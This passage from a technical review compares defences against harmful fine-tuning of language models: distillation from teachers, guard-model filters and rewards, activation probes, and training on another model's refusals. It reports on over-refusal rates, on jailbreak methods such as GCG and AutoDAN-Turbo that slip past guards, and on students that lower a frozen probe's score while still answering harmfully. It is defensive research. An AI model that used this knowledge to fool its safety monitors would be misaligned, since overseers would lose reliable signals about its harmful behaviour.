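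| Aligned model | As released | Self-taught | No teacher, maths (*Jailbreak to Protect*) | No teacher, news (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 18.7 | 13.9 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 5.9 | 4.9 | 59.1 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 22.8 | 20.6 | – | 49.2 |

By this comparison, the ready-made teachers look much more useful. The self-taught models' harmful scores are at least 27 points lower than those of the same models without a teacher, and about 60 points lower for Llama. The true gap could be much smaller, because harmful scores depend heavily on the training settings. *Jailbreak to Protect* trained for three passes through the data and *AsFT* for ten, and their figures for Gemma differ by 27 points. Still, only a large error would erase the benefit altogether.

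*Jailbreak to Protect* also bears on the classification argument, because it reports that plain fine-tuning on maths left Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a harmful score of 33.0 even when the customer's data contained no harmful examples. A perfect filter could only have given the student clean data, so in those settings filtering alone would have left the model less safe than it was on release. The self-taught Llama's score of 13.9 suggests that distillation accounted for some of the protection.

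### Why a self-taught model stays close to where it started

When a model teaches itself, distillation can mostly only preserve what the model already does. If the experiment used the same loss as ReFT's main method, teacher and student began with identical weights and predicted the same next-token probabilities, so the soft labels initially had no effect. They affect the student only after the customer's data has changed it, and then they pull it back towards the original model, including its mistakes.

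Self-teaching replaces the dataset's refusals with soft labels taken from the model's own probabilities. If the model wrongly begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sure", these labels don't correct the mistake, whereas training on a written refusal would make that token less likely.

This explains why the scores stayed near their starting points, but not why Llama's improved by nearly five points. Some other effect of the training must have contributed, and the experiment doesn't isolate it.

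LDIFS, another defence that Ham, Jang and colleagues tested, gives some support to this reading. It penalises a student for drifting away from the original model's internal representations, and it has no filter. With 10% harmful data, it held the harmful score at 17.2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 4.1 for Gemma-2-9B-it, both near the scores of the released models and not far from those of the self-taught ones. Keeping a model close to its original state may therefore be enough to achieve most of what the ready-made teachers did. But LDIFS barely helped Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a smaller model from a later generation, which scored 71.0 compared with 72.2 under plain fine-tuning.

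Results from the 2026 version of the KAIST paper, *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, also suggest that self-teaching falls short because it lacks the refusals. Base models trained on customer data and BeaverTails refusals without a teacher scored 1.2 for Llama, 1.9 for Gemma and 1.5 for Qwen. All three scores are lower than those of the aligned models that taught themselves, and much lower for Llama and Qwen. If these figures are right, most of ReFT's advantage over self-teaching comes from training on the refusals, though the 2025 version's score of 14.0 for a base Llama without a teacher weakens this explanation.

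### The cost of starting from a base model

Ham and colleagues found that base weights led to better maths accuracy than aligned ones, but they had aligned the aligned models themselves, on 10,000 examples. Meta's and Google's aligned models have had far more training and do much better on GSM8K. After plain fine-tuning in *Jailbreak to Protect*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 68.4% of the problems and Gemma-2-9B-it solved 80.0%. The base models that learned from a prepared teacher in the 2026 KAIST version reached 49.0% and 62.4%.

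The papers use different training settings, but that alone can't explain gaps of 18 to 19 points. A provider that adopts the KAIST recipe would gain safety but lose a lot of ability that the developer's aligned model already has. Keeping the aligned model as the student avoids this loss, which is a reason to take self-teaching seriously despite its higher harmful scores.

### Llama Guard and the base Llama

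Llama Guard 3's score of 7.4 is the experiment's only result from a ready-made teacher guiding a base model. Imperfect classification explains this result better than it explains the others.

The 2026 version tests how well different filters detect BeaverTails prompts among harmless prompts from another collection, JailbreakBench. The prepared teacher had an F1 of 0.934 and Llama Guard 3, as released, only 0.641. If the guard made no false alarms, its recall would be

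$$\frac{F_1}{2-F_1} = \frac{0.641}{1.359} \approx 0.47$$

Any false alarms would mean that its true recall was higher. At 47%, the guard would leave 53 of the customer's 100 harmful records in place. In the 2025 ablation, students trained on ordinary refusals scored 14.0 with all 100 harmful records present and 0.7 after ReFT's filter had removed them. Linear interpolation gives about 7.7 for 53 remaining records, close to the measured 7.4. The close match is partly luck, because harm need not rise linearly with the number of harmful records, but the missed records are plausibly enough to explain the result. Fine-tuning the guard may also fix the misses, since Llama Guard 3 filtered about as accurately as the prepared teacher after the KAIST team fine-tuned it on BeaverTails and Alpaca.

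The guard's role in distillation is less clear, because Llama Guard outputs verdicts and the paper doesn't say how it supplied soft refusals. As a fine-tuned language model, it can assign probabilities to the words of a refusal that someone else wrote, but nothing in its training suggests those probabilities would be useful. Perhaps the student trained on ordinary refusals and the guard only filtered the data. The score would then measure only the filter, which would fit the straight-line estimate.

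Llama Guard roughly halved the number of harmful answers compared with the 2025 baseline of 14.0, but would have more than tripled it compared with the conflicting 2026 baseline of 2.0. Removing harmful records shouldn't cause such an increase, so the 2025 baseline is probably the fairer one.

### The pairings that are missing

The table of 2025 harmful scores for Llama, arranged by student and teacher, shows that the experiment supports few general conclusions about ready-made teachers. A dash marks a combination the experiment left out.

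| Student | No teacher | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama Guard 3 | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base Llama-3-8B | 14.0 | – | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | – | 13.9 | – | – |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct would be the most natural teacher for a provider making a base Llama model safe. The two models share a tokenizer and a size, so the soft labels would need no conversion. The experiment did not include this setup. The resulting student would differ from ReFT's only in its teacher, whereas the students in the published comparison also differ in their starting weights.

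The result is hard to predict. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives harmful answers 18.7% of the time, so a base student that copied it closely would probably score much worse than ReFT's 0.5. But the filter would remove most of the harmful customer data, and the teacher's probabilities might be more reliable on the safety examples than on the test prompts. Unlike a self-taught model, the base student would also have something to learn from those probabilities from the first step.

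No aligned model taught a student from another family. The results for Gemma and Qwen show how those models behave as their own teachers, so a provider can't use them to choose a teacher for a Llama student. The ranking might even be misleading. Gemma's self-taught model had the lowest harmful score, but it started from the safest weights, and its filter, with 80.4% accuracy, would be the worst of the three to use for another student.

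### One dataset for training, testing and judging

The harmful customer examples, the harmful test prompts, the harmful prompts that ReFT learned to refuse and the judge, Beaver-Dam-7B, all come from the BeaverTails project. In *BeaverTails* (2023), Ji, Liu and colleagues collected prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour and generated answers with Alpaca-7B, an early open model. More than 70 crowdworkers then labelled each question–answer pair against 14 categories of harm. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) describes the usual scoring procedure, in which the judge estimates a probability for each category and an answer counts as harmful if the highest probability is above 0.4.

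The overlap is common in research on harmful fine-tuning. *Safety Anchor* (2026), for example, splits BeaverTails into separate parts for the attacker's training data, the evaluation and the defence. Ham and colleagues likewise used distinct subsets for each purpose. Separate subsets prevent a model from memorising the test if the split is by prompt. This condition matters because many question–answer pairs in BeaverTails share a prompt; the larger release has nearly 100,000 distinct pairs but fewer than 17,000 distinct prompts. Even with a split by prompt, the model still has the advantage of having trained on the same kind of prompt.

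ReFT has that advantage over the ready-made teachers because it learned to refuse 5,000 BeaverTails prompts, while Meta, Google and Alibaba trained their models to follow their own policies. The BeaverTails categories include controversial political topics and misinformation about ethics and law, where an answer that a developer considers acceptable may still count as harmful. Such disagreements could account for some of the 18.7% for Llama and 22.8% for Qwen.

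The labels are also hard to apply to a filter that reads only prompts, because they describe the whole exchange. One prompt in the BeaverTails paper is a question about how to "get rid of" homeless people, and Alpaca's answer recommends affordable housing and mental health care. A filter can't determine from the question alone whether the answer will be about housing or violence. If a prompt counts as harmful because Alpaca answered it badly, a teacher that lets the prompt through is not necessarily wrong.

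Human labellers agreed on 81.68% of safety labels. ReFT can reach 99.8% on its own test because the harmless prompts there come from Alpaca's instruction set, so it rarely has to make the difficult distinctions that people disagree on. Its lead also depends on the source of the harmful prompts. When these came from JailbreakBench instead of BeaverTails, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.887 in the 2026 version, and the prepared teacher had 0.798.

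The choice of harmful training data can matter as much as the choice of teacher. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the news task with 10% harmful data, trying four sources for that data. The harmful score was 5.2 when the examples came from HarmBench, 17.6 with their default dataset and 37.2 with BeaverTails. Harmful examples that a filter misses are therefore likely to do more damage in the KAIST experiment than some other harmful data would.

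The choice of judge is probably the smaller concern. When Yang and colleagues added Llama Guard 3 as a second judge, the two judges gave similar results, and the 2026 KAIST version reports that its method remains effective with several evaluators and on other datasets. Ji and colleagues, however, found that their moderation model, GPT-4 and human labellers disagreed more about answers from poorly aligned models. A score of 20 is therefore less certain than a score of 1, but this disagreement could hardly account for the gap between them.

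In *Jailbreak to Protect*, the provider takes refusals from a different dataset and never sees BeaverTails, which supplies only the customer's harmful examples and the test. A prepared teacher would therefore lose some of the advantage it gets when its training data and the test come from the same source. The scores of self-taught aligned models would probably change less, because their developers had already set how they respond to harmful requests.

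## Safety classifiers as data filters and reward signals

A guard model takes in and outputs plain text, so it can help train a student from any model family. It outputs only verdicts, which a provider can use to delete training data or to reward and correct the student's answers.

### How a guard reaches a verdict

Llama Guard's prompt contains a policy, the conversation to check, and instructions for formatting the answer. The policy lists hazard categories, such as violent crime or self-harm, and describes what each covers.

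The model's verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", also has a probability. Suppose that at the start of the answer the logit for "unsafe" is 1 lower than the logit for "safe", and every other token is negligible. The softmax formula gives

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{1}} \approx 0.27$$

If a guard model gives a text a probability of harm between 0.2 and 0.5, it flags the text at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.5. A provider more concerned about missing harmful text than about losing data can lower the threshold without retraining anything. A trainer who wants a graded reward can use the probability directly.

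Guards can check a prompt alone or together with its answer. Unlike ReFT's filter, a guard that checks both might catch a dangerous answer to a harmless question.

### The guards in use in 2025 and 2026

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduced the guards built by Alibaba's Qwen team and compared them with many of the best-known guards from other developers: Llama Guard (Meta), WildGuard (the Allen Institute for AI), ShieldGemma (Google), Nemotron Safety Guard (Nvidia) and PolyGuard (an academic collaboration). The table gives F1 scores in percent. The BeaverTails column reports a single benchmark, and the other columns are averages over several.

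| Guard | English prompts | English answers | BeaverTails answers | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.4 | 70.7 | 67.9 | 45.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.9 | 67.5 | 68.6 | 44.1 |
| WildGuard 7B | 85.8 | 79.9 | 84.4 | 55.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.4 | 62.2 | 62.4 | 41.7 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 82.9 | 78.1 | 78.5 | 39.1 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 87.0 | 74.0 | 79.5 | 68.4 |
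| Qwen3Guard 8B | 90.0 | 83.9 | 86.6 | 85.1 |

Llama Guard 3 is still common in 2026 research, but it is one of the weaker guards compared here, and Llama Guard 4 is no better overall. On BeaverTails answers, Llama Guard 3 trails WildGuard by more than 16 points. The KAIST team took its harmful data from BeaverTails and used Llama Guard 3 as its only ready-made guard teacher, so its results may understate how well a better ready-made guard could do.

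Qwen3Guard's averages slightly overstate its performance because they use whichever of its two modes scored better on each benchmark, which a provider could only know by already having the correct labels. The modes differ in how they treat a third label, "controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ. Strict mode counts this content as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. With either mode fixed, the average for English prompts is about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's. Qwen3Guard still leads on English answers, where strict mode alone averages 83.6.

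The guards also differ in what they label. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard can label an answer as a refusal, so a trainer can use them to detect over-refusal as well as harm. Qwen3Guard also has a streaming version that classifies each token as a model generates it, while most open guards classify an answer only once it is complete.

Qwen3Guard was trained on 1.19 million examples, compared with roughly 10,500 for the original Llama Guard. Some of Qwen3Guard's prompts come in pairs with similar wording, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, to keep the guard from treating "make" as a sign of harm. ReFT's training data had no such pairs.

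### Llama Guard as a filter, before and after tuning

In the 2026 version of their paper, Ham and colleagues tested filters on harmful prompts from five sources. ToxicChat consists of messages that real users sent to a chatbot. GCG appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, and AutoDAN-Turbo automatically rewrites requests as jailbreaks. The harmless prompts always came from JailbreakBench. These are the F1 scores in percent:

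| Harmful prompts | Llama Guard 3, untuned | OpenAI Moderation | Linear classifier | Prepared teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 64.1 | 67.8 | 83.5 | 93.4 |
| JailbreakBench | 88.7 | 74.7 | 69.8 | 79.8 |
| ToxicChat | 57.0 | 44.4 | 75.7 | 87.0 |
| GCG | 89.7 | 81.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 9.3 | 52.2 | 48.4 | 82.1 |

The prepared teacher does best on every source except JailbreakBench. The KAIST team trained the linear classifier on Llama-3-8B's activations, using BeaverTails and Alpaca, the same two datasets used to prepare the teacher. On BeaverTails, this classifier closes about two thirds of the gap between Llama Guard and the prepared teacher, so much of Llama Guard's deficit there probably comes from unfamiliarity with the dataset.

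Familiarity with the data can't explain the results on GCG and AutoDAN-Turbo, where the linear classifier does badly and the prepared teacher scores 34 to 40 points higher. Llama Guard scores 9.3 on AutoDAN-Turbo because it misses attacks. It scores 88.7 on JailbreakBench, which has the same harmless prompts, so mistakes on those prompts don't account for the low score. More generally, attackers can disguise harmful data so that guard models don't flag it.

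The comparison uses a teacher threshold of 0, but the 2025 fine-tuning results used 0.9. The lower threshold flags more prompts of both kinds, so these scores don't exactly describe the filter used to get the low harmful scores in the 2025 version.

After tuning on BeaverTails and Alpaca, Llama Guard filtered data about as well as the prepared teacher. Ham and colleagues then used the tuned guard to clean the customer's data for plain fine-tuning and for seven published defences. The table shows results for five of these eight methods, averaged over uploads with 0%, 10%, 30% and 50% harmful data.

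| Method | Harmful score, unfiltered | Filtered | Maths accuracy, unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.8 | 1.7 | 39.3 | 41.3 |
| RepNoise | 43.8 | 2.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 |
| Vaccine | 24.8 | 1.3 | 22.0 | 18.2 |
| Booster | 37.1 | 1.3 | 44.1 | 43.1 |
| Antidote | 36.4 | 1.2 | 45.1 | 44.5 |

After filtering, all eight methods score between 1.0 and 2.2, so the choice of defence hardly matters for safety on this task. The prepared teacher averages 0.9, which is about eight fewer harmful answers per 1,000 than plain fine-tuning with filtering.

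The prepared teacher has a clearer lead in maths accuracy, averaging 47.0%. Nearly all of that lead comes from starting with base weights, because a base model trained on ordinary refusals without a teacher reached 46.5%.

The paper doesn't include the obvious next experiment, which would give the same base model a tuned Llama Guard as its filter and ordinary written refusals. The 2026 ablation tested a similar setup, using the prepared teacher's filter and ordinary refusals without distillation. With 10% harmful data, this gave a harmful score of 0.6 and an accuracy of 46.5%. If the tuned guard filters as well as the prepared teacher, it should produce similar results.

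The tuned guard also worked across model families. When 10% of the data was harmful, it reduced the harmful score after plain fine-tuning from 26.1 to 1.3 for Gemma and from 11.3 to 1.7 for Qwen. One tuned Llama Guard could therefore filter data for students from all three families, whereas the KAIST method prepares a new teacher for each.

So preparing the filter mattered much more than whether it was a guard or a purpose-built teacher. But the tuned guard and the prepared teacher had both been trained on the dataset the harmful customer data came from. A real provider doesn't know what harmful data to expect, so it would need to tune its guard on a wider mix of data.

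### When clean data isn't enough

The tuned filter failed badly on one task. When the harmless customer data came from AlpacaEval, plain fine-tuning gave a harmful score of 46.5 with the filter and 23.7 without it. The harmful examples still came from BeaverTails, and the filter classifies each prompt separately, so it should have caught them as often as it did among maths problems.

The harmless data is the more likely cause. General instructions train a model to comply with all sorts of requests, which can weaken its refusals even if every harmful example is gone. The other methods' results fit that explanation. SafeInstruct, which mixes refusals into fine-tuning, scored 4.9 with the same filter, and the prepared teacher, which also supplies refusals throughout, scored 2.4.

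The paper doesn't explain why filtering made plain fine-tuning worse. Task performance also more than doubled, from 32.7 to 67.9, and removing harmful examples and a few false positives seems unlikely to account for such a large gain. The filtered and unfiltered runs may have differed in some other way. It is safest to compare the filtered runs only with one another, and those results suggest that a provider needs refusals in the training data as well as a good filter.

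### A guard can only pass on its own policy

Llama Guard 3's election category covers only "factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes". *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) points out that this omits persuasion and targeted manipulation. A campaign message could be accurate and still exploit a particular voter's fears. If no other category applies, a filter that follows this policy will keep the message, and a reward based on the policy will not penalize the student for writing it.

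The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how much the verdicts of two safety classifiers can differ. On politically sensitive Chinese prompts, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 19.8, and Qwen3Guard 8B scored 88.6 in strict mode. Flagging every prompt would have scored about 76, because 862 of the 1,412 prompts counted as harmful. The Qwen team built the test to its own policy, which includes a category for politically sensitive topics, so the result is weak evidence of which guard is better in general. But a student trained on Llama Guard's verdicts would learn very little of Qwen's political policy.

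Policies differ in strictness as well as coverage. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard 8B scored 91.4 on prompts from Aegis, a dataset with a broad definition of harm, but 68.8 on OpenAI's more permissive moderation set. In loose mode, it scored 76.0 and 81.3. The Qwen team found that labels from guards and benchmarks vary more for prompts than for answers, possibly because some policies block borderline prompts while others allow them and check the answer. This inconsistency is a problem for providers that filter customer data by prompt alone.

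A provider can rewrite a policy category in the guard's prompt, but a guard trained on the old wording may not follow the new wording reliably. López-Ávila and colleagues at Multiverse Computing instead built training data to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and still answer ordinary questions about politics. The student model wrote its own refusals, and WildGuard checked only that they were refusals, so the training didn't depend on a guard's definition of political harm.

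The version with the lowest rate of unsafe answers refused 84.75% of harmful political prompts, up from 9.47%. On three general safety benchmarks, its rate of unsafe answers, as judged by Llama Guard 3, fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But it also refused 74% of the 250 harmless questions in XSTest, which are written to sound dangerous, up from 2% before training. Llama Guard 3's verdicts alone would not have shown this increase in unnecessary refusals.

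Training on pairs of similar prompts, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer, helped. On 1,539 new pairs, wrong refusals fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, but correct refusals also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model answered about 443 more harmless requests and failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones. Whether that trade-off is good depends on the deployment, and a safety classifier with no category for political persuasion can't measure it.

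### A guard's verdict as the reward

In reinforcement learning, a student writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a reinforcement learning experiment in which the teacher is the 4B guard and the student is Qwen3-4B, a small model that can answer directly or reason in writing first.

The training prompts were plain and disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset. Qwen3-4B wrote eight answers to each prompt. The team dropped any prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because the training method relies on differences between answers to the same prompt.

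The guard-only reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the reasoning and the final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. A refusal is nearly always safe, so it earns a reward of 1. Adding harmless prompts to the training set wouldn't have fixed this, because refusing those would have earned the same reward.

The hybrid reward also used a helpfulness score $h$ from a separate model:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\,h) & \text{if the reasoning or answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\,h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

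If three answers all have a helpfulness score of 3, the unsafe one gets a reward of −10, the refusal gets −5, and the safe answer that isn't a refusal gets 3. The reward therefore favors refusing over causing harm, and answering safely over refusing.

The team evaluated the students with two other models, WildGuard and the much larger Qwen3-235B, so that a student couldn't score well just by exploiting Qwen3Guard's mistakes. Qwen3-235B isn't fully independent of Qwen3Guard, since a version of it helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. The results below are percentages for direct answers. The Arena-Hard column gives the share of comparisons that the student won on a benchmark of difficult general requests.

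| Reward | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Safe, by WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Guard only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| Hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 |

The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, and the report doesn't specify whether the 96.6% refusal rate covers all of them or only the harmful ones, so it is unclear how much of that rate is over-refusal. If it covers all 2,210, the guard-only student must have refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts, or 64%. If it covers only the harmful ones, many developers would consider it a good result.

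Either way, the student didn't start refusing everything. Its Arena-Hard win rate fell by only one point, and its scores on maths and coding tests barely changed. Any over-refusal was probably concentrated on harmless prompts that resemble the training prompts, and standard capability benchmarks contain few of those.

The student trained with the hybrid reward refused only 5.3% of the time on a test made up mostly of harmful prompts, yet WildGuard rated 98.1% of its answers safe. It had learned to give harmless answers to harmful requests, because the reward penalised refusals even where a refusal would have been appropriate.

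Answers of this kind are harder to judge than refusals. The two judges differed by only 0.3 points on the guard-only student, but by 11.6 points on the hybrid one. The harsher judge still rated more than one in eight of the hybrid student's answers unsafe. In reasoning mode, accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, also fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

The experiment added both a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing, so it can't show which of them prevented the mass refusals. A provider that wants plain refusals of harmful requests would probably apply the penalty only to harmless prompts, so it would need to know which prompts are harmless.

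### Combining a guard with a stock refusal

Many deployed systems run a guard alongside a language model and replace any answer the guard rejects with a fixed refusal. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) used this whole system as a teacher because they wanted the benefit of a guard on devices with too little memory to run one.

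The stock refusal makes up for a guard's inability to write refusals. Suppose the original model answers prompt $x$ with $y$, and the guard gives that answer a probability $a$ of being safe. The system's final response $r$ then has the distribution

$$p(r \mid x, y) = a\,\mathbb{1}[r = y] + (1-a)\,\mathbb{1}[r = y_{\text{refuse}}]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. When $a$ is 0.9, the student should mostly reproduce the original answer, and when it is 0.1, it should mostly give the stock refusal. The training prompts need no labels, because the guard's verdict determines the target.

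The student is the original model with its weights frozen. Training adjusts only 100 *soft prompts*, which are learned vectors placed in front of the user's prompt as if they were extra tokens. They add about 9% to Llama 3 3B's computation per token, while running a 1B guard alongside it would add 39%.

Alfarra and colleagues compared the KL divergence and the total variation distance as measures of the gap between student and teacher. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For any score between −1 and 1, the average scores of student and teacher can differ by at most twice this distance, so a distance of 0.05 allows a difference of at most 0.1. The training optimises an easier approximation based on log-probabilities, so this guarantee is useful only if the true distance also ends up small.

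On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the two methods gave similar safety scores. They differed greatly on 2,000 BeaverTails prompts labelled safe:

| Model | Refusals of prompts labelled safe (%) |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 3B | 27.25 |
| With the guard attached | 35.90 |
| Soft prompts, total variation | 36.10 |
| Soft prompts, KL | 84.60 |

The total-variation student closely matched its teacher, including the teacher's extra refusals. The KL student refused more than twice as often, although its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, was only about a point below the original model's. The high starting rate of 27.25% probably reflects the dataset, because BeaverTails labels describe whole exchanges and a model may have good reason to refuse some prompts labeled safe.

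The measured safety gain depends on the judge. With Llama Guard 3 1B as the teacher and the larger Llama Guard 3 8B as the judge, total-variation training improved safety on HarmBench by about 20% for Llama 3 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, rated the original models much safer. Under this judge, the share of safe answers rose from 92.25% to 98.25% for Llama 3 1B and from 95.75% to 98.5% for Llama 3 3B. Over 400 prompts, that means unsafe answers fell from 31 to 7 for the 1B model and from 17 to 6 for the 3B model. Since a guard from a different family also found an improvement, the students had clearly learned more than how to satisfy Llama Guard.

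The team also trained soft prompts by reinforcement learning, with the guard's safety score as the reward. A basic algorithm barely improved safety on HarmBench, and a more elaborate one was hard to tune and brought no consistent gains over it. A student with so few trainable parameters seems to learn much better by copying ready-made refusals than by optimizing a score.

Other work distils large safety classifiers into smaller ones. *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier with 435 million parameters to match Llama Guard 3's outputs, using an existing labelled dataset and synthetic examples. The smaller classifier's average F1 on four benchmarks was 73.6%, compared with 70.8% for Llama Guard 3, and it used less than a quarter of the compute. It doesn't make any chatbot safer until someone uses it, but a provider that has to check millions of customer examples might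 well prefer it to the original.

### Classifiers that read the student's activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. The refusal feature can serve as a simple probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, used probes as the only safety signal for two models that readily comply with harmful requests: Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its refusal direction removed, and an early Mistral model that had little safety training.

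The researchers fitted the probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails. The student then generated its own answers, and the probe gave each token's activation a score $z$, with positive values indicating harm. The loss for a single probe was $\max(0, 1+z)$, which is zero when $z \le -1$. A KL term kept the student close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests.

If the probe stays frozen, the student can lower the loss without becoming safer. In a simplified case with one activation, harmful answers have a value of 2, harmless ones have −1, and the probe's score is that value. The loss on harmful answers is 3. If training shifts every activation down by 3, harmful answers move to −1, harmless ones move to −4, and the loss falls to zero. But the student may still write the same harmful answers, and the two groups are as far apart as before, so a new probe with its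 boundary at −2.5 would separate them perfectly.

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports that with frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the student's answers still scored above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which rates how much an answer helps with a harmful request on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, using the student's current activations, harmfulness fell substantially and general ability changed little. The paper reports that fitting a new probe from scratch at every step also works.

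The safety gained this way was also hard to remove. When the researchers deleted the refusal direction from the students trained with updated probes, StrongREJECT scores changed by −0.03 to +0.07. The same procedure raised the standard Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.09 to 0.76.

A probe fitted to the student only once can become unreliable as training changes the student's activations. A frozen guard avoids this problem because the student can affect its verdict only through the text it writes, although the student may still learn to write text that fools the guard. ReFT's filter also avoids this problem because it reads the frozen teacher's activations.

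Such a probe can become outdated even if nobody trains against it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined models after fine-tuning on harmless data. Where refusals had weakened, a frozen probe at the last token of the chat template kept only 38% of its original separation between harmful and harmless requests, and a refitted probe kept 67%. A frozen probe at the last token of the request itself lost none. A provider that wants to reuse one probe across several rounds of fine-tuning should therefore probably apply it at the last token of the request.

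Even with updated probes, the students didn't learn to refuse. In the ETH Zurich and Tübingen experiment, the best students explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the Llama student interpreted "bomb" as slang for a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers were garbled, especially those from the Mistral student. The probe penalised harmful activations but gave the students no example of a good answer to a harmful request.

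## Training on refusals written by another model

An aligned model can write the example answers that probes and guard models can't supply. A trainer sends it a list of harmful prompts, collects the replies, discards any that comply and fine-tunes the student on the rest. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's reply $y$ of $n$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

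where $q$ is the probability that the student gives to each token of the reply, based on the prompt and the tokens before it. This is ordinary off-policy fine-tuning with hard labels. Because the trainer needs only text, the teacher can be a closed model with a different tokenizer.

The text of a refusal doesn't show how likely the teacher was to refuse. Suppose a teacher refuses a certain prompt seven times out of ten. A trainer who samples one reply will probably get a refusal, and the student will learn to refuse that prompt as if the teacher always did. That may make the student stricter than its teacher, but the trainer can't tell from one refusal that the teacher sometimes complies.

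The replies also cover only the prompts on the list. If every prompt is harmful, the data don't show which similar-looking requests the teacher would answer. If the list contains no jailbreaks, the data don't show how the teacher handles them.

### Copying Claude's refusals

An early test used Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, as the teacher. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs*, sent 510 unsuitable prompts to nine models. Claude had the highest refusal rate, at 94.5%. Its refusals were also the most uniform, and 93% of its replies began with one of three phrases.

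The team kept a prompt for training only if both Claude and the student had already answered it safely. They then picked 50 of Claude's replies at random and fine-tuned the student on them for 50 passes. The refusal rate rose from 84.7% to 92.9% for Vicuna-7B, from 87.7% to 92.9% for Vicuna-13B, and from 85.5% to 92.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The 50 training prompts appear to come from the same 510 prompts as the test, which would normally inflate the scores. The selection rule limits this problem because it allowed only prompts the student had already refused. Vicuna-7B's 42 extra refusals must therefore have been on prompts outside its training data, though from the same collection. A model should refuse every test prompt, so the experiment can't show whether over-refusal also rose.

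The students copied Claude's wording. Before training, Llama opened 60% of its replies with "I cannot". After training, it opened 89% with "I apologize", a phrase Claude used only 58% of the time.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on its own safe replies after rewriting their opening phrases. This raised Llama's refusal rate by 4.3 to 5.5 points, more than half its gain from Claude's replies. Vicuna-7B gained 2.0 to 3.7 points, compared with 8.2 from Claude's replies, and Vicuna-13B hardly changed. A standard opening may help some models, but something else in Claude's replies also helped the Vicuna models.

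### o1-mini's refusals in ten languages

A much larger experiment had the opposite result. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted to improve refusals outside English, where safety training is often weaker. The figures below come from the paper's October 2026 revision.

The teacher was o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It answered 28,190 prompts from XSafety, a multilingual safety dataset. Three aligned student models trained on the answers using LoRA. The test was MultiJail, which has 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. GPT-4o labelled each answer to these prompts safe, unsafe or invalid. An invalid answer is irrelevant or not a natural sentence. The jailbreak success rate is the percentage of answers labelled unsafe.

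| Student | Before training | After, main run | After, average of repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 | 13.9 | 12.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0 | 21.6 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 8.6 |

In the main run, the rate rose for all three students, by as much as 16.6 points for Gemma. Repeated runs confirm the increases for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama, whose rate was slightly below its starting point in three of four runs. (The paper gives Llama's average as 12.73, but the four listed runs average 12.37.)

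Those three Llama runs didn't produce a safer model, though. The share of safe answers fell from 77.3% to about 71%. The share of harmful answers also fell slightly, but that was because the share of invalid answers rose from about 10% to 17%.

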